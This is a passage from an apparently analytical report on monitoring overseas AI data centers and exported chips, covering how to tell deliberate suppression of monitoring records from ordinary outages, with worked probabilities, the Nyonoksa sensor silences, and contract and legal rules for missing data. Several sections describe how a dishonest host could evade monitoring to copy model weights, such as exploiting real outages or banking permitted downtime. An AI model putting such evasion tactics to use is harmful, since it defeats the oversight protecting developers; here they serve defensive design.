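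CNAS argues that operating licenses need no secret monitoring and no insecure back doors. This is fair as security engineering, since a chip that waits for a signed file doesn't have to accept commands from outside. But the argument won't satisfy a host that worries about sovereignty, because withholding the file has the same effect as ordering the chip to stop. Licensing circuits can also have bugs, which Petrie acknowledges could block legitimate use.

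NVIDIA denies that its chips have any such feature. *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (Mujtaba) quotes the company's statement to Reuters that "There is no kill switch," and adds that neither NVIDIA nor a remote actor can disable one of its GPUs. NVIDIA said the same when it announced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act would also bar the government from requiring a kill switch. NVIDIA does use the idea for software, which is very different from letting an outsider disable a customer's chips. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026) describes Sentry, a product that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary.

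On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that NVIDIA expects the service to help customers demonstrate compliance when the Commerce Department audits them. The requirement may cover Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary.

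But Converge Digest describes the Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only, so it can't suspend the chips when contact is lost. If a host blocks or uninstalls the agent, NVIDIA will see the reports stop while the chips keep running. NVIDIA can then send someone to inspect the site, since it already inspects customers' sites after delivery, or refuse to sell the host more chips.

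## Telling suppression from ordinary failure

When a stream stops, the cause may be a broken cable or deliberate blocking by the host, and the two can look alike from outside. Tanzania's government cut off the country's internet around an election in October 2025, and a power failure caused a similar outage on June 27, 2026. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, found that the two events left nearly identical traces in traffic data from Cloudflare, a company that runs a large global network.

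A gap alone can't settle which it was, but a developer can work out how far the gap should raise its suspicion. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio:

`likelihood ratio = P(gap if there is misconduct) / P(gap if there is none)`

The developer starts with the odds of misconduct before the gap, meaning the probability that the host is misbehaving divided by the probability that it isn't. The developer then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after the gap.

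### One silent link, then two

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance on any given day, or about 3.6% a year, that the host is doing something it would want to hide. Suppose also that the chance of a gap is 90% on such a day, because the host would probably cut the stream, and 1% on an ordinary day.

The likelihood ratio is 90, so the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to 90 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.9%. Equivalently, in 10,000 days, or 27 years, the developer should expect about 100 innocent gaps and roughly one that hides something.

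So a gap multiplies the odds of misconduct by about 90 and still leaves it very unlikely. Someone who started with a probability of 1 in 100, though, would end at 48%. Two people can therefore agree on how much a gap should raise the odds but disagree about whether to accuse the host, because one trusted the host more beforehand.

If a second link has the same 1% failure rate and the links fail independently, both fail on only 1 in 10,000 days without misconduct. A host that cuts one link to hide something will presumably cut the other too, so the chance of both failing under misconduct stays at 90%. A double failure is therefore 9,000 times as likely with misconduct as without it, and the probability of misconduct after one is 47%.

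That jump depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose half of each link's failures come from a common cause, such as a power cut, that silences both links on 0.5% of days:

| What stopped | Chance if misconduct | Chance if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.9% |
| Two independent links | 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 47% |
| Two links with a common cause on 0.5% of days | 90% | 0.5% | 179 | 1.8% |

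Because both links can fail from a common cause, the second link only doubles the suspicion. A third link on the same power supply would add almost nothing. Reducing the shared failures is more useful. If a battery for the recorder cut them to 0.05% of days, silence on both links would imply about a 15% chance of misconduct.

A common cause can disable two backups at once, even when multiplying their small individual failure rates makes that look practically impossible. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centers meant to back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the Iranian strikes of March 2026 took out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which broke customers' standard recovery plans.

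### How often links fail innocently

The 1% in the example is invented, and a developer would have to replace it with a measured rate. Recent events in the Gulf give some idea of what to expect.

Undersea cable cuts are a poor explanation for complete silence. The Red Sea cuts that slowed both Emirati carriers began on September 6, 2025. NetBlocks, a monitoring group cited in Fortune (2025), blamed poor connections in several countries on failures near Jeddah in two cable systems, SMW4 and IMEWE. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025), Microsoft's cloud traffic never stopped. Microsoft rerouted it and warned customers to expect delays. A host that blamed such a cut for a silent recorder would have to explain why a stream of a few kilobits per second couldn't be rerouted too.

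The detours may not always be available. Most of the UAE's cables come ashore at one port, Fujairah, according to bne IntelliNews' *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint*, so one attack could cut two carriers' cables. Repairs could also take far longer than usual. TeleGeography's *Navigating Hostile Waters* explains that a repair ship needs a permit to enter the waters where the fault lies and must stay still while it works, which makes it an easy target. In May 2026, The National (2026) quoted the maritime data company Windward as saying that Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused all its repairs in the region. Alcatel had not commented. So innocent cable faults in the Gulf are probably rare, but one could last for months.

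A developer should count how often new outages begin, and count each outage once, however long it lasts. The strikes on Amazon's sites were a handful of events, but some of the affected data centers were still out of action in mid-September, more than six months later. Counted by the day, customers of those data centers had a failure rate above 50% for most of the year, which is useless for judging a new gap somewhere else.

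It should also use what it knows about the day in question. If a missile has just hit the building, a gap is about as likely with misconduct as without it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability of misconduct stays at 1 in 10,000. If a cable cut has slowed the whole region and a fragile link has a 5% chance of failing that day, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 0.2%. However, a war may raise the prior, since a host that expects to lose access to the model has more reason to copy it.

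Length tells the developer surprisingly little. These outages come from Ohlsen's review and from Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026):

| Outage in 2026 | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, January | Undersea cable fault | 63 hours |
| Republic of Congo, March | Unexplained, during an election | 60 hours |
| Cuba, mid-March | Collapse of the national grid | 30 hours |
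| Saint Lucia, June | Fiber cut | 20 hours |
| Sudan, April (ten times) | Government order, to stop cheating in exams | 3.5 hours each |
| Iraq, June (three times) | Government order, to stop cheating in exams | 90 minutes each |
| TalkTalk, United Kingdom, March | Never published | 75 minutes |

The two outages in Congo lasted almost the same length of time, but the cable fault left 18% of normal traffic running, presumably over other routes, while the March outage cut traffic to nearly zero. Congo had also shut down the internet for its two previous presidential elections.

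The exam shutdowns are deliberate and have nothing to do with any data center, but they would cut off a recorder in Khartoum as thoroughly as a cover-up would. Proving that a government cut the link on purpose therefore doesn't prove that it wanted to hide the records.

### How often equipment fails inside the building

Records from individual chips go missing much more often than whole streams do, because there are so many chips. Cankaya and colleagues derive their estimate of 96 failures a day from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips:

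`16,384 × 54 × 24 / 419 = about 50,700 chip-hours per failure`

They round this to 50,000 and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 chips:

`200,000 × 24 / 50,000 = 96 failures a day`

The researchers offer this figure only as an order of magnitude. It describes training, in which thousands of chips work on one job, and they found no comparable data for chips that answer users' questions.

Other evidence roughly supports this figure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer B200 chips, which would mean about 123 a day for 200,000 chips. With so few failures, the true number could easily be anywhere from 70 to 200 a day. The same paper cites an estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster would fail about every 30 minutes, which is also 96 failures a day for 200,000 chips, though that estimate may rest partly on the same Llama data.

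A more serious problem is that the failure rate varies over time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) followed one of Meta's clusters for a year and found periods with about 2.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and others with about 17.5. If each server holds eight chips, that would be 60 to 440 failures a day in a 200,000-chip cluster.

If failures always averaged 96 a day, chance would move the daily count by about 10 either way, and a host that faked 50 failures in a day would stand out. But the average can rise sevenfold, so 50 extra failures could come from a bad batch of parts or a software update. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening for suspicious failure rates, but the developer should also follow up on individual chips. A chip that really broke should return after repair or turn up in a box of spares, and one that never reappears may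 have been taken out of the building.

None of these failures would explain a gap in the door and login records, which don't depend on any particular AI chip. The recorder does depend on its network connection, but network equipment is very reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between its servers and their rack switches fail in a month, and that 0.051% of the switches have a critical error or crash. A recorder with one such link and one such switch would lose its connection this way about once in 77 years. Planned maintenance and power cuts will interrupt its records more often, but the developer would have good reason to doubt a host that blamed a broken switch twice in one year.

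### The stations that fell silent after Nyonoksa

On August 8, 2019, something exploded at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Rosatom, Russia's atomic energy corporation, said that five of its employees had died and that the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to 16 times its normal level. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Rofer (2020) wrote that the accident seems to have happened while a crew was lifting the missile's reactor from the seabed.

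Russia had seven radionuclide stations that could have helped identify the fuel. They belong to the network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which looks for secret nuclear tests. The stations sample the air for radioactive particles and send the results to the CTBTO in Vienna, where all the treaty's signatories can get them. The mix of isotopes can show what kind of device released them.

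The seven stations began to fall silent two days after the explosion, and by August 13 only two were still sending, according to Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's head, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any particles. Its arrival times, as the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* read them, can be set against the silences:

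| Station | When the plume would have arrived | What the station did |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | August 10, midday | Silent from August 10 |
| Kirov | August 11, midday | Silent from August 10 |
| Zalesovo | August 13, evening | Silent from August 13 |
| Bilibino | Possibly August 15 to 18 | Silent from August 13, back by August 20 |
| Peleduy | Not given | Silent by August 13, back by August 20 |
| Ussuriysk | Not near the plume | Kept sending |
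| Kamchatka | Not near the plume | Kept sending |

Meduza (2019) identified the two stations that kept working. When Peleduy and Bilibino returned to service, Zerbo said they were "backfilling data", meaning they were sending what they had stored, and praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) listed only Peleduy and Bilibino as back in service on August 23.

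Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On August 20, though, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary for any country". Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that he had no precise information about whether the stations were transmitting (The Moscow Times, 2019). Ryabkov had a legal point, because the treaty has never come into force and its network operates provisionally. But it is odd to bring up a right to withhold data if they are late only because of a network fault.

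#### Could five stations fail by coincidence?

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the probability that the silence was a coincidence. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) summarizes his finding that five stations would be extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other, and even less likely to do so within days of a nearby radiological accident.

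A rough calculation supports the first part. Radionuclide stations do fail for ordinary reasons. Hamani, Johannsen and colleagues report in *Successes in improving Data Availability for RN station with long term issues* that the CTBTO had to fit power conditioners at many of them to reduce failures. Suppose each Russian station had a 5% chance of falling silent in a given week, which is probably an overestimate. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least five of the seven falling silent in the same week would be about 1 in 166,000.

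But there is no reason to assume the failures were independent. Bushuev and Lasica report that the CTBTO pays for the stations and Russia's Defense Ministry runs them. A single operator may use one communications contractor, install the same faulty update everywhere, or route all its data through one center. If such a shared fault silenced most of the stations in one week out of 1,000, it would be 166 times more likely than five separate failures. The independence calculation therefore rules out a string of unrelated breakdowns, but not a shared fault or a deliberate shutdown.

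Choosing between those two requires looking at which stations failed and when. If a fault disabled five of the seven stations at random, the chance that the survivors would be the two away from the plume is 1 in 21, because seven stations allow 21 pairs of survivors. Someone hiding the plume would leave exactly that pair running, so the likelihood ratio is at most 21 in favor of suppression. But a real network fault might not be random. Ussuriysk and Kamchatka are both near the Pacific, so a fault farther west could have missed them, although it would also have had to reach Bilibino in the far northeast.

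The timing is harder to attribute to an ordinary failure. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* noted that the two stations closest to the site went offline just before any particles were likely to reach them. Zalesovo, much farther east, went offline on the day the plume was due there. A shared technical fault would more likely have taken all five stations offline together. Jeffrey Lewis, another Middlebury analyst, called the pattern "fairly suspicious", and Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, also thought it could indicate a deliberate shutdown.

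The prior probability of suppression should also be much higher here than the 1 in 10,000 in the data center example, because a military that has just lost a secret reactor has a far stronger motive than a host on an ordinary day. The evidence as a whole makes suppression by far the most likely explanation, although nobody outside Russia has produced an order to switch the stations off.

Suppression didn't keep the secret for long, because later that month Russia's own weather service published a list of isotopes from Severodvinsk that pointed to a reactor. Pollack says this openness could suggest that the stations went silent by coincidence, but then cites the calculation against it. It may equally mean that the weather service didn't know what another agency was hiding. By the time the list came out, the silent stations had also attracted attention. Lewis wrote that "making guilty parties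 act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification."

### When records go missing because of what they contain

Nyonoksa is an example of what statisticians call data missing not at random, in which the chance of losing an observation depends on what it would have shown. In a survey, for instance, the richest people may be the most likely to skip the income question. The average reported income is then too low, and surveying more people doesn't fix it.

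In the same way, the two stations that kept sending couldn't show that the air over Russia was clean, and a collector that receives 99% of a data center's records, all of them harmless, can't assume that the other 1% are harmless too. The missing records would resemble the rest if the host dropped them at random, but if it dropped the ones it wanted to hide, the 99% that arrived would contain none of them.

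The collector can test whether losses are random if it has a count of each kind of missing record. A single sequence counter doesn't provide this, but the recorder can keep a separate count for each kind and put all the counts in every heartbeat. Suppose that in one month the recorder made 10,000 records, including 20 night-time administrator logins, and that 100 records never arrived. If the losses were random, each login had a 1% chance of being lost, so the collector should expect to lose 0.2 logins. The chance of losing three or more is about 1 in 1,000, so losing three would look abnormal even if a total loss of 1% looked normal.

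The same pattern can have innocent causes. Overloaded logging software loses records when activity is heaviest, which can be during a break-in. The gap can also lead to the login. If the link fails at 1:50 a.m., an administrator may log in at 2 a.m. to repair it, and the same fault delays the record of that login. Planned maintenance can produce a similar pattern because companies often do it at night. The developer should ask the host to announce maintenance in advance and check whether a suspicious login came before or after the gap began.

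Padding makes this test more informative. If the stream is padded and the missing records are still mostly logins, either the fault is inside the recorder or someone already knew when the logins would happen.

### Signs that separate a failure from a cover-up

A gap that begins just before a sensitive event, such as an administrator login, is more suspicious than one that begins at random, but only if such events are rare. If administrators log in 12 times a day at random times, there is about a 15% chance that a login falls within ten minutes of the start of a given gap. If they log in once a week, the chance is 0.2%. The developer should decide beforehand which events count as sensitive, because someone who searches a busy log after a gap will nearly always find a coincidence.

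**Other traffic.** A cut cable stops all the traffic it carries. If customers in Dubai and London were still getting answers from the model while no records were arriving, the building had power and a working connection, and the fault was confined to the recorder or its stream. The developer often runs the service and can check this in its own logs.

Outsiders can also check routing, because networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can reach. When a provider in Grenada failed in February 2026, its announcements vanished at the moment its traffic reached zero, and Cloudflare suspected a routing fault. In both of Iran's national shutdowns early that year, most of the country's older IPv4 addresses stayed announced while traffic disappeared, so Cloudflare inferred that the government was filtering traffic. Nearly all of Iran's newer IPv6 addresses stopped being announced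 in January, but this began several hours before traffic dropped, and Cloudflare doubted that it was the direct cause. If a data center's addresses stay announced throughout a claimed network failure, its routers are probably still working. Routing data doesn't show whether the host, its carrier or the state is doing the filtering.

A broken link drops door records, logins and attestation results in the same proportions as the recorder produces them. If only logins are missing, the gap needs another explanation.

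A cut cable interrupts delivery but leaves no hole in the stored backlog, so a hole there means that the recorder stopped working or that someone removed records.

A lost backlog is strong evidence of suppression after a cable fault, but almost none after physical destruction such as a missile strike. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon can't recover customers' data in Bahrain or data held only in one of its three UAE zones. A recorder in one of those buildings would probably have lost its backlog too, without anyone trying to hide it.

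Innocent operators often give reasons that others can check. Congo's national telecoms company named the cable that had failed, and Cuba's electricity company posted updates as it restored the grid. But Orange Guinée and TalkTalk never gave a detailed cause for their outages, so an unexplained gap isn't very suspicious by itself. A bare denial is even weaker evidence. On January 5, 2026, Ugandan authorities dismissed talk of an election shutdown as false, then ordered one eight days later.

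#### Adding the signs to the example

In the earlier example of two links that share a common cause of failure, both have gone silent and the probability of misconduct is 1.8%. The developer then finds that the building's other traffic continued normally. Suppose this happens in 80% of cover-ups, since a host prefers to keep its business running, but in only 5% of innocent double failures. The finding is then 16 times as likely in a cover-up as in an innocent failure, which raises the probability of misconduct to 22%.

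When the links return, the backlog may arrive complete, fit the chain and contain nothing unusual. If that happens after 90% of innocent failures and 10% of cover-ups, the probability of a cover-up falls back to 3%.

Or part of the backlog may be missing. Suppose that this follows 70% of cover-ups and 5% of innocent failures in general. The ratio is 14, and the probability appears to reach 80%. That answer is wrong, because it treats the two signs as independent. The continuing traffic has already ruled out most power cuts and cable faults, so the innocent explanations that remain are mostly faults in the recorder itself, and a broken recorder often loses records. If half of those faults leave a hole in the backlog, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability is 29%:

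| What the developer has learned | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both links silent | 179 | 1.8% |
| Other traffic continued | 16 | 22% |
| Then: backlog complete and harmless | 0.11 | 3% |
| Or: part of the backlog missing, signs treated as independent | 14 | 80% |
| Or: part of the backlog missing, allowing for a broken recorder | 1.4 | 29% |

This is the same error as multiplying the failure rates of two links that share a power supply, and it is easier to make with signs than with links. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by opening the recorder. Finding a burnt-out power supply would sharply lower the 29%, while finding a perfectly working recorder with a gap in its log would raise it.

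These numbers also assume that the host misbehaves when it likes and then suppresses the records. A patient host could instead wait for a real outage. The example's 10,000 days include about 100 innocent single-link gaps. If the one day of misconduct falls on one of them, the chance that any given gap hides something is 1%, almost the same as before. But most of the signs no longer help, because the cable really is broken, the neighbors are offline too, and the host's explanation checks out. Only the backlog can still reveal the misconduct, so the recorder's storage and battery matter most when the host clearly didn't cause the outage.

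## Rules for missing data and the incentives they create

A host is more likely to fake an outage, or exploit a real one, if gaps in the records have no consequences. Even an honest host would then have little reason to pay for a second cable or a better battery. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on the consequences of a gap.

### Why silence can give a host away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published what is now called the unraveling argument. Suppose each seller knows its product's quality, scored from 0 to 100 with every score equally likely. A seller can prove its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so every seller above 50 would prove its score. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would prove their scores too. This continues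 until only the worst sellers have no reason to prove their scores, so buyers can treat silence as the worst case.

An honest host benefits from showing the developer a complete and harmless log. If links never failed, such a host would keep the stream running to avoid being suspected of theft, and the developer could treat any gap as proof of misconduct. This works only if the developer can detect gaps, which counters and heartbeats make possible, and responds to them.

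Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the argument breaks down if some sellers have no evidence to show. Buyers then can't tell an unlucky seller from a bad one. Suppose a fraction q of sellers have no evidence. The rest stay silent if their score is below some threshold t, and a seller exactly at t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average score of all silent sellers:

`t = [q × 50 + (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [q + (1 − q) × (t/100)]`

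The solution is

`t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)`

| Sellers with no evidence | Scores that sellers hide | Share of all sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Below 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | Below 9.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01% | Below 1.0 | 1% | 99% |

Even a small number of accidental failures can hide many deliberate ones. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, shrinks the range of hidden scores only about ninefold.

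The last column would be far too pessimistic for a data center, where almost every day's log is harmless. But Dye's model accounts for the host's reaction to the rule, which a likelihood ratio with fixed probabilities leaves out. If the developer excuses gaps easily, the host will use more of them to hide something. The host also partly controls q, since it can leave a bad link unrepaired and keep the excuse.

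### Filling missing hours with a worse number

Operators of US power plants have faced this temptation for decades. Many must continuously measure the sulfur dioxide in their chimneys and hold an allowance for each ton they emit, so a broken monitor could save them money. Federal rules (40 CFR Part 75) make the operator fill each missing hour with an estimate that gets worse for the operator as the monitor becomes less reliable.

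The table follows eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the text current in August 2026. The last column is an invented example of a 30-hour gap at a plant that normally measures 200 parts per million:

| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 260 |
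| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile of those hours | 280 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same | 350 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 1,000 |

For the longer gaps in the first two rows, the operator must use the before-and-after average if that is higher. Availability, as defined in eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, normally covers the plant's last 8,760 operating hours, which is equal to a year of continuous operation. If a new plant has no valid earlier data, the eCFR text requires the maximum potential value from the first missing hour.

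This is a gradual version of the unraveling argument. An operator with a good record gets a neutral estimate, and one with a very poor record gets the worst case. An operator can also lower the estimate with evidence, for example by showing that a plant's sulfur dioxide removal equipment was working during the gap.

The neutral estimate leaves a loophole. A plant with a perfect record could switch off its monitor 18 times in a year, for 24 hours each time, and still have 95% availability. During each outage, it could burn dirtier fuel and report the average of the clean hours on either side. Doing this deliberately would be illegal, but it wouldn't show in the reported numbers.

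A government that limits how much computing a site may do could copy Part 75 fairly directly. Computation adds up hour by hour, as emissions do, so an overestimate for missing hours would use up a definite amount of the site's limit. If 100,000 chips go unmonitored for three hours, the government could count 300,000 chip-hours against that limit, as if every chip had spent the time on forbidden work.

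The method works less well for model weights. At 1 gigabit per second, a full copy of the model can be sent out in a little over two hours, so once records are missing for that long, the developer has to assume that someone has a copy. Longer gaps make little difference, because a second copy does much less harm than the first.

### Manual reports from fishing boats

Many fishing vessels must carry a device that reports their position by satellite, so a captain who wants to fish in a closed area has a reason to let it fail.

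The European Union's 2011 implementing rules dealt with tracking failures without deciding whether they were deliberate. If a vessel's tracking device broke down at sea, the captain had to send its position by other means every four hours. The vessel could finish its trip, but it couldn't normally leave port again until the device worked. If a vessel went silent for 12 hours on more than three occasions in a year, its government had to have the device checked and investigate possible tampering. The EU revised its fisheries control law in 2023, so the current requirements may differ.

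A data center could use both ideas. When the main link fails, the developer's staff can phone in the latest hash-chain value every four hours. This is better evidence than a captain's position report, which can be false, because the host can't invent a chain value that will match the backlog. The equivalent of staying in port is a ban on new weights, chips and administrator accounts until the stream is working again. The ban gives the host a reason to fix the link quickly, and an honest host loses little in the meantime.

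### When a court may assume the worst

American judges face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit has lost emails or logs. Until 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough for an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the missing evidence was bad for the party that lost it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, and in at least one situation the D.C. Circuit, as having accepted negligence. According to the official committee note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, companies had spent excessive effort and money on keeping data because they feared severe sanctions.

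Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in force in its new form since December 1, 2015, replaced this with a series of questions. As quoted in Exterro's *FRCP & E-Discovery*, it works roughly like this:

1. The rule applies only to electronic information that a party should have kept because of a current or expected lawsuit.
2. The party must have lost it by failing to take reasonable steps.
3. If the other side can restore or replace the information, the matter ends there.
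4. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. The judge may go further only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

Law360's *Spoliation Rule Remains Ambiguous Despite Amendments* (2019) lists the sanctions that require intent. The judge can presume that the lost information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case by ruling against the party responsible. Allman's *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (2024) describes the rule's aim as a uniform standard, but Law360 points out that the rule doesn't specify how to judge intent.

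The third and fourth steps would work well in a hosting contract. If the backlog arrives complete, the developer has its records and little to dispute, but the remedy can match the harm if some records are gone.

The intent test is harder to adopt. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal messages and question its employees under oath. A developer can't do that to an Emirati ministry, so it could almost never prove intent, and a host that cheated would only have to look careless. A contract therefore needs a different event to substitute for proof of intent.

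The rule also covers only electronic information. *Rule 37(e)* notes that it left the law on physical evidence unchanged. An American court could therefore apply different standards to a recorder someone had smashed and to the records it held.

### The attribution problem

A failed check looks the same whether the host cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. In a working paper on verifying AI agreements between rival states, Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

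Excusing these anomalies weakens deterrence. A host that wants to stay undetected should behave if

`chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating`

Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 billion to the host, and being caught would cost it $4 billion in lost contracts and chips. The chance of being caught then has to exceed 25% to deter the theft. If monitoring detects 90% of thefts but the developer dismisses four out of five anomalies as malfunctions, the chance is only 18%, and the theft is worth attempting.

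Treating every fault as cheating is no better, because the estimated 96 chip failures a day in a large cluster would lead to about 35,000 accusations a year. Cankaya expects an agreement run this way to collapse quickly, and cites the mistaken confidence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

He proposes first testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical and where they come from. The parties then agree on a fault allowance, the rate of faults they will treat as ordinary, and on what happens when faults exceed it. Each stage of an investigation requires the host to disclose more, and the investigation must end by finding either technical error or malice. The agreed rate also protects the host, because each deliberately triggered fault in his design can leak one bit of information to the other side.

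Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, which he considers partly a political question. He also warns that an attacker can practice on a replica of the monitoring system. A host could use one to rehearse fake malfunctions until they looked ordinary, so investigators shouldn't rely too much on how a fault looks.

Allowing some unexplained gaps also lets a dishonest host hide deliberate ones. Suppose an honest site averages two unexplained gaps a month, and the parties tolerate up to five. If the gaps occur at random, an honest site will exceed the limit only about once in five years. But a dishonest host could add three deliberate gaps in a typical month without exceeding it.

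The developer can counter this by investigating a random fifth of all gaps, including those within the allowance. If a host faked three gaps a month, the developer would have a 49% chance of investigating at least one in the first month, and would almost certainly investigate one within a year. A host that needs only one gap would face a 20% chance of investigation. That is below the 25% in the example, even if every investigation succeeded, so the developer should also investigate every gap that coincides with a sensitive event.

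### Saving up permitted silence

Contracts often express an allowance as a percentage of uptime. A promise of 99.5% a month sounds strict, but it permits

`0.005 × 720 hours = 3.6 hours`

of silence in a 30-day month. Ordinary failures might use this up a few minutes at a time. A host with a good link can save it all for one night, and at 10 gigabits per second 3.6 hours is enough to send out 16 terabytes. If the count restarts each month, the host can also go silent late on the last day and stay silent for 7.2 hours, using two months' allowance in one go.

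Counting over the previous 30 days at every moment, instead of by calendar month, removes the second trick. To stop the host from saving up silence, the allowance can build up slowly and stop at a cap:

`new allowance = min(cap, old allowance + 0.5% of the time since)`

Each minute of silence then reduces the host's allowance. The allowance grows by half a percent of elapsed time, or 7.2 minutes a day. With a cap of 10 minutes, a host that has had no failures for a year can still be silent for only 10 minutes, less than the 13 minutes needed to copy a terabyte in the earlier estimate.

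A determined host could still do it in two nights. If sealed equipment limits outgoing traffic to 1 gigabit per second, the host would need about two and a half weeks and would have to use nearly every permitted minute, a pattern that accidental failures rarely produce.

An honestly run site will sometimes exceed the cap because of an hour-long outage. Exceeding it should therefore start an investigation but carry no penalty by itself.

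The allowance should also be larger for delivery gaps than for recording gaps, because the backlog can't fill a recording gap. A reasonable contract might allow several hours of late records a month but require an investigation of any recording gap longer than a minute or two.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering what should happen when a check on an exported chip fails. In June 2026, Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the House's annual defense bill. The amendment would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department names.

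If the mechanism can't confirm this, the chip's owner isn't automatically presumed to have done anything wrong. The department's final rule "may include" a duty to report the failure to BIS after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Reportable failures would include evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, such as disabling the mechanism or feeding it false signals. Breaching the rule would violate US export control law, so a company could be penalized for concealing a failed check even if the failure itself was innocent.

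This seems a sensible starting point, but it depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable time. Someone can fly a crate of chips to another country in a day, so if the department allowed a month for repairs before any report, the report would come far too late to stop the shipment. It would be better to require a brief notice within hours and allow longer for the repair and explanation.

The mechanism also doesn't have to send anything continuously. Huizenga would let the department choose among periodic audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company, location checks by timed signals, and other methods. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as stricter ones in the Gulf than in Norway. If it required only audits, no data would be due between visits, so none could be missing. Rehman (2026), a blogger who read the version that a House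 committee passed in March, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive.

The amendment's scope matters more to a developer that keeps model weights in Abu Dhabi. The department would study ways to detect both illegal diversion of chips and illegal access to them, but the requirement itself covers only diversion. A chip that stayed in its rack would meet the requirement even if a forbidden customer used it remotely.

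The bill has since moved closer to becoming law. In July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate's defense bill, which was due to carry the act, because of the Iran war and the defense bill's cost, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. By October, the House had passed its own version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

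Senator Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills on December 3, giving the last approval they needed to go into the final defense bill, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, expected the text within days and described the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress still has to pass the bill, and the June wording on failed checks may not have survived the negotiations.

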